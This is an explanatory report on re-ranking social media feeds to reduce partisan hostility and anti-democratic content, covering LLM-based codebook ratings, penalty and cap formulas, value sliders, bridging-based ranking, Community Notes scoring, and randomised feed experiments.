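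Irony can reverse the meaning of a post. "Great idea, let's cancel every election we might lose" is probably an attack on undemocratic practices, but taken literally, it supports them. A reader who knows the author will usually recognize the irony, but a model that receives only the text has less evidence of it.

News organisations and people who report abuse are at particular risk of being misrated when they quote others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite accounts from members of minority groups who posted racist language that others had used against them and found that platforms treated the posts as hate speech. The X system rated posts together with quoted text and link previews, so it could have rated a journalist's post quoting a militia leader's threat as support for violence. A headline reporting a politician's call to reject an election could also affect the rating of a neutral post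 that linked to it.

The wording of the instructions can affect all of these errors. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) treats a model's sensitivity to its prompt as a reliability problem, because a good measure should give stable results under similar conditions. Two prompts that a person would consider equivalent may produce different ratings for the same post. Replacing the model can also change the ratings. With identical prompts, alpha for biased evaluation of facts was .737 with GPT-3.5 and .507 with the newer GPT-4, so a platform cannot assume that a more capable model will follow its codebook more closely.

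### Checks to run before using a score

1. **Complete the rules.** List every combination of features and make sure that each has exactly one rating. For a rule with three features there are only eight combinations.

2. **Find enough rare cases.** If a model catches only half of all calls to reject an election, it still has a one-in-four chance of catching both when the test contains two. With 100 examples and a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Finding that many requires a targeted search, and a separate random sample is needed to estimate how often the model flags harmless posts.

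3. **Report every variable separately.** Give the agreement for each one beside the result of always choosing the most common answer.

4. **Repeat the measurement.** Rate the same posts on a second run, with reworded prompts, and again whenever the model changes.

5. **Use outside raters from both parties.** Publish the model's agreement with each group as well as with the average.

6. **Test matched posts.** Change one thing at a time, such as the party named, the dialect, or whether the author endorses a quotation or condemns it.

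7. **Measure the effect on readers.** Show randomly chosen people posts with high and low scores, and check whether their attitudes differ in the way the score predicts.

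## Using the score to rank posts

Once each post has a rating, a platform has to decide how far the rating should move the post. Suppose that, in the opening example, the angry attack (A) gets 18 on the 8-to-24 scale, the calm explanation of a policy (B) gets 9 and the holiday photo (C) gets 8. B gets one more point than C because the codebook adds a point for taking a political stance on a controversial issue. The engagement scores are still 0.34, 0.11 and 0.10, so a platform that ignores the ratings shows the posts in the order A, B, C.

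### Sorting, removing, labelling and demoting

The simplest method is to sort by the rating alone. Jia and colleagues did this in their downranking feed, which put the posts with the highest ratings at the bottom. In the example, the order becomes C, B, A. The researchers' feed contained only political posts, but in an ordinary feed, most recipes, football scores and holiday photos would get an 8 and rank above every post that takes a political position. Hundreds of posts would also tie, so the platform would need another rule to order them.

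Jia and colleagues also tested a remove-and-replace feed, which kept the engagement order but replaced anti-democratic posts with pro-democratic ones from their stock of 405 posts. Replacements are harder to find on a live feed. Piccardi and colleagues had a similar problem when they added hostile posts to some participants' feeds on X. They couldn't search everything on the platform, so they used posts that X had recommended in the previous 24 hours to other participants with the same political leaning.

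A third feed left every post in place but blurred the anti-democratic ones behind a warning that readers could click to remove. This feed hid the least, but it was the only one of the three that made participants feel the platform threatened free speech.

To reduce hostile content on X, Piccardi and colleagues demoted any post that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. They calculated how far to move it as follows:

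places moved = position in the feed × number of attitudes × 10

A post in third place that expressed four attitudes would drop 120 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so most would have stopped scrolling before reaching it. Participants with this feed saw 91.2% fewer such posts than the control group. X's own ranking still had some influence, because a post with four attitudes would drop 40 places from the top of the feed but 400 from tenth place.

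### A penalty in the weighted sum

A platform can also include the civic rating as a term in the weighted sum it already uses. Such sums often come with hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms.

The rating first needs a convenient scale. Subtracting 8 and dividing by 16 makes it run from 0 to 1:

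h = (rating − 8) / 16

This gives 0.625 for A, 0.0625 for B and 0 for C. The platform then multiplies h by a weight, L, and subtracts the result from the engagement score S:

new score = S − L × h

If L is zero, the rating has no effect. If L is very large, posts are sorted by rating, and engagement only breaks ties. The table shows the effect of values in between.

| L | Attack (A) | Explanation (B) | Photo (C) | Order |
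|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 | 0.110 | 0.100 | A, B, C |
| 0.2 | 0.215 | 0.098 | 0.100 | A, C, B |
| 0.4 | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.100 | C, A, B |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.100 | C, B, A |

The calm explanation falls below the photo once L exceeds 0.16. The attack stays above the photo until L passes about 0.38, and above the explanation until about 0.41. A platform that started cautiously, with L at 0.2, would therefore demote the explanation and leave the attack at the top.

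This happens because the attack has a large lead in engagement, while the other two posts are almost level. A penalty big enough to overcome a lead of 0.24 will easily reverse one of 0.01. At L = 0.41, each point on the rating scale lowers a post's score by about 0.026, more than twice the gap between the explanation and the photo. GPT-4's totals differed from the human coders' by 1.2 points on average, so an ordinary rating error could change the order of these two posts. The engagement scores are invented, but the same thing will happen whenever hostile posts have a large lead and ordinary posts are close together.

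A better codebook would help, since posts shouldn't be demoted for taking a stance. But random errors would remain, and they would still demote some ordinary political posts before the penalty was large enough to push down the hostile ones.

### Penalising only high ratings

The platform can avoid most of this by ignoring low ratings. If it sets a threshold at 14, for example, h is 0 for any rating up to 14 and (rating − 14) / 10 above that. The attack's h is then 0.4, and the other two posts have no penalty. As L rises, the attack falls below the explanation at L = 0.575 and below the photo at L = 0.6. The explanation stays above the photo at any L, and would stay in the same place even if the model overrated it by five points.

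The drawback is that a fairly hostile post rated 13 keeps all its engagement. Such posts may also be unusually engaging. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2018 remark by Mark Zuckerberg that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. If this also happens near a demotion threshold, the posts just below it could end up at the top of the feed. Lowering the threshold to 10 would catch more of them but leave the explanation a margin of only one point, less than GPT-4's average error.

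A penalty that starts at zero and grows with the rating also reduces the effect of errors near the threshold, compared with a yes-or-no rule. With L at 0.6, a post rated 15 loses 0.06. A flat penalty large enough to move the attack to last place would subtract more than 0.24 from every post above the threshold.

Facebook tried a method that needs no hostility rating. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts. If the platform in the example ignored predicted replies to political posts, the attack would score 0.04, the explanation 0.06 and the photo, which isn't political, 0.10. The explanation would rank above the attack, and the platform would only have to recognise political posts, which is easier than recognising support for undemocratic practices. But all political posts would rank lower relative to other content,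 including the tenants' call to a lawful march.

### A cap on the rating

Because engagement can offset a penalty, a platform that wants a firm limit can instead maximise engagement subject to a constraint. If a feed has room for k posts, the problem is to choose the posts that

maximise S₁x₁ + S₂x₂ + … + Sₙxₙ

subject to (r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ) / k ≤ c

Here r is a post's rating, c is the cap on the average rating, and x is 1 if the platform shows the post and 0 if it doesn't. If there is room for two of the three posts, the platform has three options:

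| Posts shown | Total engagement | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.45 | 13.5 |
| A and C | 0.44 | 13 |
| B and C | 0.21 | 8.5 |

Under a cap of 13, the platform shows the attack and the photo. It again drops the calm explanation first, because replacing it with the photo lowers engagement by only 0.01. Under a cap of 12, the platform must drop the attack, and could not show it even if its predicted replies doubled.

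A given cap often leads to the same choice of posts as some value of L, but the two methods respond differently when conditions change. If hostile posts become more common before an election, more of them get through under a fixed L, whereas the platform must penalise them more heavily to stay within a cap.

A cap on the average can still allow many attacks in a long feed. With a cap of 12, a feed of 50 posts could contain 20 attacks rated 18 if the other 30 posts were photos rated 8. The algorithm would fill those 20 places with the most engaging attacks it could find. Limiting the share of posts above a threshold would avoid this and be easier to explain to the public.

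YouTube already uses constraints of this general kind. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a system that protects secondary goals while the platform pursues a main one. It looks for the smallest weights that keep every secondary measure M at or above a minimum m:

minimise w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ², subject to Mᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every i

A cap on hostile content would fit the same framework with the sign reversed. To choose the weights, YouTube shows randomly selected pairs of videos to users in a small fraction of requests and records how they respond. The system then tries many sets of weights, works out which video in each pair would rank higher under each set, and estimates the effect on the secondary measures. It repeats this regularly, for example every day. In 100 past A/B tests, these estimates correlated at 0.82 with the results on the live platform.

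Chang and colleagues tested the system with a change to the ranking model that they knew would reduce one secondary measure. The measure fell by 13.40% with a weight that staff had set by hand, but by only 2.25% when the system adjusted the weight automatically. Chang and colleagues describe the measure only as a property of the videos, and nothing suggests that it was a civic one. The experiment shows that a platform can hold a second goal nearly steady while its ranking model changes, as long as it can measure the goal reliably for each video.

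### Ranking by several values at once

A platform may want to promote several values together. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users give each of Schwartz's 19 values a weight from −1 to 1, where a negative weight means "show me less of this". A post's score is the dot product of these weights and its 19 ratings, which run from 0 to 6:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Tied posts stay in the order the platform gave them. The table applies the formula to the three posts, with invented ratings for four of the values. The first user gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −1. The second gives the security of society a weight of 1 and pleasure a weight of −0.5.

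| Post | Caring | Security of society | Power | Pleasure | First user's score | Second user's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| B: explanation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C: photo | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | −2.5 |

The first user sees B, C, A, and the second sees A, B, C. Although the second user's weights don't reward hostility, the attack in A comes first because it expresses more concern for the security of society and none of the 19 ratings measures its insults.

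The weights also determine how values trade off against each other. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security 0.25, a post needs four times as much personal security to match one that expresses tradition. Because points are added, a post that expresses several values weakly can rank above one that expresses a single value strongly. If five values each have a weight of 1, a post rated 2 on all five gets 10 points, while a post rated 6 on only one gets 6. A linear formula also can't represent a conditional preference, such as wanting to see more caring, but only in political posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose a linear formula because it is common in industry and easy to interpret, and they say a more flexible rule would be harder to explain and oversee.

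### Whether users can recognise the result

Nineteen weights are useful only if people can see how they change the feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested this in two experiments, presented at CHI 2026, a human–computer interaction conference. In the first, 141 American users of X completed a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's "For You" feed and made two feeds of 20 posts, one with X's top choices and the other ranked by a value that the person held strongly. Participants said which feed contained more of that value, and they did this four times with different values.

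Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. If people who couldn't tell the difference guessed and were right half the time, participants recognised about 52% of the feeds. Caring was much easier to spot (89.7% correct) than freedom to determine one's own actions (62.0%). Participants did no better than chance at spotting the value of avoiding upsetting other people, though only 17 trials used it.

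In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Everyone saw 19 sliders but, depending on their group, could move at most one, two, three, four or five, or as many as they liked. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. With the same allowance for guessing, the true recognition rates were about 45% and 23%.

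Most of the decline came between one slider and two or more. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the overall trend across the number of sliders was too weak to distinguish from chance. They suggest that people find it hard to think about several values at once. The feeds may also have been less distinctive, since 20 posts expressing five different values have no obvious theme. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. In either case, a platform that offers 19 controls should expect that many users won't be able to tell whether the controls work.

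On average, the value rankings were almost uncorrelated with X's own order, although individual correlations ranged from −0.57 to 0.67. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That may be true, but their formula leaves out engagement, so there was little reason to expect the two orders to match. A commercial platform would probably add the value score to its engagement score, and the resulting feed would be closer to its current one.

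People may also recognise a feed without wanting to use it. Participants tried the sliders in a single session, so they had no chance to tire of their choices. Their slider settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average), perhaps because people want some things from a feed that they don't consider important in life. *Alexandria* (2025) tested a larger library of values, with weights on the same scale, and found that users often turned up knowledge, usefulness and wisdom. They often turned down spam, collectivism and adherence to norms, so the settings users choose may not favour civic goals.

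### How platforms set the weights

In the example, setting L at 0.41 treats each rating point as worth about 2.6 likes per 100 views. Data about posts cannot show that this is the right trade-off. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* argues more generally that trade-offs cannot come purely from the bottom up, so designers eventually have to choose some overall measure of success. Software can then search for the weights that maximise it.

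That search is difficult even when the measure is just how many users come back. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that there was no agreed method for it. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Records of past behaviour are more plentiful, but commenters often differ from other users in ways that analysts can't fully correct for.

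Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after an A/B test of one or two weeks, which could lead them to reject a civic term too soon. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality terms, including those that demoted clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group.

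These examples concern content that annoys the people who see it, so they may not apply to partisan attacks that many users enjoy. But they show that a two-week result can be the opposite of the long-term effect, so a platform should test a civic penalty for months before deciding how much it loses from the penalty.

Surveys are another source of weights. A platform can ask a random sample of users about particular posts, train a model to predict the answers, and add the predictions to the sum. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. But the predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 with users' answers.

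Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose a way to avoid setting each weight by hand. They start from an "anchor", a rare action that gives strong evidence about whether a user valued something. For Twitter notifications, the anchor was pressing "see less often". A statistical model then estimates what clicks and other common actions indicate about value, based on how they relate to the anchor. The platform can update the model as behaviour changes.

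The method would be hard to extend to democratic values because it needs an action that reveals them. Someone who presses "see less often" on a post attacking a party may object to the post's hostility or may support that party. For a civic penalty, an A/B test can measure the engagement and exposure to hostility that each value of L produces, but someone still has to judge how much engagement to give up to reduce that exposure.

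### What a reranker never sees

Outside researchers can also reorder only the posts that a platform sends them. X's system starts with more than a thousand candidate posts, but Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension received batches of 35, five of them advertisements. The extension never received posts that X had already rejected as unengaging, however civil or informative they were.

An extension can demote posts more easily than it can promote them, because it can't raise a thoughtful reply that X left out of the feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that their participants' original feeds were already rich in pleasure and novelty, and that personal values were more than twice as prominent as social ones. A user who asked for more concern for others therefore had a limited supply of such posts to draw on.

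A platform could apply its ratings earlier, when it gathers candidates, which would probably change feeds much more. The platform could also change what the engagement model learns. If users like the civil posts that a new ranking shows them, the model may begin to recommend more of them even without the rating. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it in a single session. An extension that ran for months might produce some of the same effect, since X would record how the extension's users responded to the reordered feed.

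## Ranking by approval across political groups

A score based on a codebook depends on how a model rates the text of a post. The main alternative is to score the post by who approves of it. Approval from supporters of both parties serves as a proxy for the civic value, so nobody has to define partisan animosity or decide how much an insult counts.

This approach is called bridging-based ranking. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define its goal as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, which creates space for "productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". Platforms can rarely measure how a single post affects trust, so Ovadya and Thorburn look for signals that could serve as proxies. They find diverse approval the most promising, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree with the post's author.

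Diverse approval requires support from different political groups, whereas one large party can supply a majority alone. It also differs from showing people more posts from the other side, which some research suggests can make relations worse. Readers can approve of a post without agreeing with it, for example because they think an opponent has argued fairly. But diverse approval is a proxy for trust, and Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that the evidence for its validity is limited.

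### Average approval and shared approval

Suppose a platform has equal numbers of users from two parties and knows what share of each party approves of two posts.

| Post | First party | Second party | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 55% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Y | 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 45% | 0.225 |

Ranking by the average puts X first, while ranking by the minimum or the product puts Y first. If four-fifths of users belonged to the first party, X's lead in average approval would grow, with 76% for X and 49% for Y. The minimum and the product would stay the same because they don't depend on party size, so a large party can't outvote a small one.

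The two formulas can also rank the same posts differently. A third post with 95% and 25% approval would score higher than Y on the product (0.2375) but lower on the minimum. The product lets high approval in one party partly make up for low approval in the other, while the minimum counts only the party with lower approval. Choosing between them is therefore partly a judgment about fairness.

Ranking by shared approval can demote a post that the codebook misses. The calm proposal to set aside an election result got only 9 to 11 points out of 24 because it contained no insults. If 40% of the losing party and 2% of the winning party approved of it, the product of the two rates would be 0.008, and the post would rank low in the feed without any model needing to detect an undemocratic practice.

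### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes adding context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature that the company uses on Facebook, Instagram and Threads instead of third-party fact-checkers. Both systems select notes rather than posts in a feed, but Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reported in June 2025 that X was testing a way to highlight posts that appeal to people who normally disagree.

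X cannot simply multiply two approval rates, because the ratings don't come with party labels and most volunteers never rate any given note. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe Twitter's solution, a form of matrix factorisation. This method estimates hidden characteristics of raters and notes from the pattern of ratings. With 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", the model predicts user u's rating of note n as

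predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general intercept, which reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
- fᵤ × fₙ is the viewpoint term. Each rater and each note has a position on a single line, and the term raises the prediction when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.
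- iₙ is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that the other terms leave unexplained.

The model's line represents whatever division best accounts for the ratings, whether or not that division is political. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared the results with data on ideology from 13 countries and found that the algorithm does capture the main polarising divide.

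To fit the model, the software looks for the values that minimise this sum over all the ratings:

Σ [(actual − predicted)² + 0.15(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)]

The first part penalises wrong predictions, and the rest penalises large values. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints, the model explains ratings by viewpoint where possible. A note gets a high intercept only when viewpoint cannot explain its popularity, which happens when people with opposing viewpoints rate it helpful.

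In a simplified case, suppose that raters on one side have a viewpoint of +1 and those on the other −1, that all are equally lenient, and that μ is 0.2. The formula then gives these results for four notes:

| Ratings | Note intercept | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One side only, 90% helpful | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Both sides equally, 90% and 90% helpful | 0.61 | 0 |
| Both sides equally, 90% and 20% helpful | 0.30 | 0.34 |
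| Both sides equally, 50% and 45% helpful | 0.24 | 0.02 |

In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below counted as "not helpful", and notes in between needed more ratings. Only the second note in the table passes. A simple count would give the first two notes the same score, since 90% of raters found each helpful.

The last two notes have the same approval rates as posts X and Y, and the intercept is higher for the note that matches X. When both sides rate a note in equal numbers, the intercept behaves like an ordinary average. One-sided notes fail because the threshold is high. In this example, a note that everyone on one side calls helpful also needs about 32% of raters on the other side to call it helpful. A platform that ranked posts with this formula but left out the threshold could therefore put X above Y.

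Twitter also filtered the raters. After a first round of scoring, it removed anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written poorly rated notes, and then ran the model again. These filters removed about half of the raters. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence, however careful they are. Raters also have a reason to guess the outcome because, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), their rating score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't.

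X has since added separate models for regions where the programme is well established, for newer regions and for particular topics, according to documentation updated in early March 2025 (X, 2025). It has also added a rule for notes that both sides reject. Under this rule, a note counts as "not helpful" if at least three raters on each side have judged it, its average helpfulness is at most 0.4 on each side, and the mean of those two averages is at most 0.3.

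### Whether the selected notes help readers

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the notes on random samples of users outside the programme. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone. People who saw notes chosen by the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", were 22% less likely to agree.

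The company used that survey to choose between algorithms, so the result may overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. A new survey in April 2022 found a 26% reduction, although it included some notes that scored too low for publication. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. So although volunteers with different viewpoints had approved the notes, members of the public from the two parties did not approve of them equally. A feed that relied on a small group of raters could have the same problem.

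### Volume and delay

By March 2025, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, volunteers had written 1.9 million notes and given them 135 million ratings, or about 71 per note. Since then X has let AI accounts propose notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 notes from 24 such accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. These were 7.4% of all notes in that period, which implies a total of about 425,000, or 2,000 a day. Many notes are being proposed, but each one still needs ratings from people with different viewpoints.

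In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the Community Notes algorithm on simulated notes and found that it suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful ones. A simulation lets researchers know which notes are helpful, but the fraction suppressed depends on how they assume raters behave.

X has also deliberately slowed publication. Since 3 March 2025, every note that reaches the required score has waited another 30 minutes for more ratings. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its "helpful" status, X can hold it for up to 180 minutes, up from a maximum of 30 before the change. This wait is in addition to the time volunteers take to write and rate the note.

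The delay reduces the number of notes that appear and then vanish, but it doesn't prevent every reversal. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain that the algorithm keeps updating a note's status after publication, so a note can disappear and later return. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that became "helpful" about three hours after a volunteer proposed it and lost that status about a day later, after the account it corrected had asked its Telegram followers to vote against the note.

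Waiting is even harder for a feed, which has to rank a new post before anyone has reacted to it. If the platform shows the post only to its author's supporters, it won't learn what the other side thinks. It could show each new post to a small sample from both parties first, but those users would see many posts that the ranking would later reject.

### Predicting approval when ratings are missing

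Outside researchers also cannot see which users liked a post on X. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues on Facebook, Reddit and X, three of the five rankers looked for bridging posts using language software, without any cross-party ratings.

Two of the three relied on Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit first known for detecting toxic comments. Jigsaw later added experimental classifiers for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One ranker moved posts up according to their average score on these qualities. The other subtracted from that average the average score for negative qualities such as insult, moral outrage and alienation. In an invented example, a post that scored 0.6 for compassion, 0.3 for curiosity and 0.9 for reasoning would get a bridging score of 0.6 from the first ranker. If its negative qualities averaged 0.4, the second ranker would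 give it 0.2.

The first ranker, which Stray and colleagues call "Uprank Bridging", scores text against constructs, as Jia and colleagues did, and doesn't measure anyone's approval. It needs the same checks for validity. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* mistakenly describes it as a way to identify content with cross-partisan endorsement. A curious, well-reasoned argument for a tax cut may score well but please only one party. The tenants' angry call to a march could appeal to renters in both parties despite a low score.

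Perspective will also shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which adds that requests for access closed in February and that users will get no direct help in moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that depends on shared measuring tools. Anyone who wants to compare a replacement with Perspective should score the same posts with both before the end of 2026.

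The third ranker, "Diverse Approval", comes closer to the original idea. It used a language model to judge whether a post would be "valuable, interesting, and engaging" for both an average Republican and an average Democrat. If a political or social post failed this test, the ranker replaced it with one that passed. The model needs only the text, so it can judge a post as soon as it appears. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the competition that selected the ranker, lists both Ovadya and Thorburn among its designers.

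### Objections to agreement as a civic value

Ranking by approval across parties can favour bland posts. If 85% of each party likes a holiday photo, the product of its approval rates is 0.72, more than three times that of post Y. Ovadya and Thorburn worry that a bridging feed could fill up with cat videos, which would do nothing for political understanding. "Diverse Approval" avoided this by replacing political posts only with other political posts. This stops photos from displacing political posts, but a post thanking firefighters would probably still rank above a proposal for how to pay them.

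Asking users a better question may help more. Community Notes asks raters whether a note is helpful, so they can approve of a note even if they dislike its conclusion. A like doesn't show whether a user agrees with a post or just thinks it is well argued. A platform could ask a sample of users from each party whether a post made its case fairly, which would give critical but honest arguments a better chance of ranking above posts that are merely pleasant.

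A true statement that helps one side may never pass. Suppose a court finds that an election was lawful, and 90% of the winning side but only 15% of the losing side rate a note reporting this as helpful. In the simplified model above, the note's intercept would be 0.28, well below the threshold. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that Community Notes therefore moderates polarising content too little by design, which creates risks in elections. This weakness is serious for a democratic objective, which should help protect losers' acceptance of lawful results.

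Wojcik and colleagues defend a strict standard, even though it misses some good notes, because showing poor ones would damage the programme's reputation and community. This makes sense for labels, since a missing note leaves the post as it was. In a feed, low shared approval would push an accurate report down. Using approval only as a bonus would soften the effect but not remove it, because every post that rises moves others down. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging may be too neutral a goal on its own where the quality of information matters more than mutual understanding. In those cases, a feed would need a separate measure of accuracy.

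Ranking by shared approval can also overlook objections from a minority spread across both sides of the main divide. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of each party, and a post mocks it. If 60% of everyone else approves and nobody in the minority does, approval is 57% in both parties. The product of the two rates is 0.32, so the post ranks above Y. Ovadya and Thorburn also warn about prejudices that left and right share.

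The platform could count the minority as a third group, in which case the minimum would fall to zero. But it would have to know who belongs to the minority, which is sensitive information, and decide which groups deserve a veto. If enough groups had one, hardly any political post would rank highly.

Some systems look for more than one divide. Polis, consultation software used in Taiwan, sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote and highlights comments with support across the groups. X's topic models could find a different division for each subject. Either method could miss a group as small as 5%. In the Birdwatch data, adding a second viewpoint dimension reduced the average prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Wojcik and colleagues took this as a reason to keep one dimension, but an overall average can hide large errors for a small group.

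People may also not want to bridge some divides. Ovadya and Thorburn cite critics who reject bridging with groups that don't respect human rights, and others who see destructive conflict as a possible driver of social change. They reply that bridging should improve conflict without suppressing it, and that engagement ranking already shapes conflict but gets far less scrutiny. The second point is fair, but it doesn't settle which divides a platform should try to bridge. Critical theorists of democracy would object to a rule under which marginalised people need the approval of comfortable people to be heard.

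Predicted approval raises a different problem, because the model estimates how an average Republican would react instead of measuring how real Republicans do. If half of the party loves a post and half hates it, there may be no typical reaction to predict. The model may also rely on stereotypes, or on the views of people who write most about politics. Errors compound because a post needs approval from both parties. If the model is right about each party 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it is right about both for only 64% of posts.

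A platform could still use predictions as a first estimate to rank a new post, then give more weight to real reactions from each party as they arrive. It could check the model by collecting ratings from members of both parties on a random sample of posts, especially those with predicted approval from both. Researchers with a browser extension could run the same check by paying a panel of Democrats and Republicans, but they could not replace the predictions with real approval for every post in a live feed.

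## Testing whether the new ranking changes people's attitudes

A feed can follow its codebook or approval rule exactly without making readers less hostile to the other party. Three teams have run randomised experiments on feeds designed to reduce this hostility. Jia and colleagues used a prepared feed on their own website, Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's real feeds on X, and Stray and colleagues changed feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit for months. All three found that the feeds reduced hostility, but the effects were smaller in the experiments closer to ordinary use.

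### Seven minutes with a prepared feed

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues recruited 1,380 Democrats and Republicans online and randomly divided them into seven groups of about 200. Six groups visited a mock social media site called PolitiFeed, where they read 60 political posts from the 405 that the coders had rated. The seventh group saw no feed. Readers spent about seven minutes on the posts and then answered a questionnaire.

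The researchers measured partisan animosity with the feeling thermometer, reversed so that 100 is the coldest feeling towards the other party. People who saw the engagement feed averaged 78.7, or about 21 degrees of warmth. The table compares the other groups with this group, adjusting for party. The 95% confidence intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Feed | Difference in animosity | 95% confidence interval |
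|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 | −12.2 to −4.0 |
| Anti-democratic posts demoted | −4.97 | −9.1 to −0.8 |
| Chronological | −4.82 | −8.9 to −0.7 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.48 | −8.6 to −0.3 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind warnings | −3.21 | −7.1 to 0.7 |
| Equal balance of liberal and conservative posts | −0.95 | −5.0 to 3.1 |

The people who read no feed were the least hostile. Reading popular political posts for seven minutes seems to have made people about 8 points colder towards the other party, and demoting anti-democratic posts prevented roughly 60% of that change. Nothing suggests that the feed with demoted posts left people friendlier than they would have been without it.

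Demotion also did no better than chronological order. The two differed by only 0.17 points, but the standard error was 2.31, so the experiment could have missed a difference of 4 points in either direction. On this evidence, a platform could have got the same benefit by sorting posts by date, without a codebook or a language model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that engagement ranking may be the main danger. They defend their method by arguing that platforms want to keep control over what users see, which chronological order doesn't allow.

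The engagement feed was a simplified version of what platforms use. It ranked posts by their total number of likes, comments, shares and other reactions, all weighted equally, and was the same for everyone. X's ranking is personalised and favours replies, so the harm from it could be larger or smaller than from the engagement feed.

None of the feeds affected support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat. Average support was only 15.6 out of 100, which left little room for a decrease. Jia and colleagues also note that this attitude is harder to change with short interventions than animosity is.

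Participants didn't seem to mind the new feeds. On a 7-point scale, satisfaction averaged 4.5 for the engagement feed, 4.8 for demotion and 5.2 for replacement, and reading times for the demotion and engagement feeds did not differ significantly. But the researchers had asked everyone to read 60 posts, so reading time is weak evidence of whether people would have opened the app again the next day.

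Warning labels were much less popular. People who saw them were more likely to say that the site threatened free expression or tried to manipulate its users, a difference of 0.57 to 0.77 standard deviations from the other feeds. Readers can see a warning but cannot easily tell that a post has moved down or disappeared, so the lack of complaints about demotion may only mean that people didn't notice it. They might object if a platform told them what it was doing.

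Jia and colleagues also say that the warnings backfired with conservatives. Among Republicans, animosity was about 2 points higher with warnings than with the engagement feed, while among Democrats it was nearly 7 points lower. With only 70 to 80 Republicans in each group, a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The test for whether the feeds affected the two parties differently was not significant either.

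### Correcting for 21 comparisons

Seven groups can be compared in 21 pairs. The p-value of a comparison is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups' feeds had the same effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below .05. With 21 comparisons, at least one p-value is quite likely to fall below .05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons.

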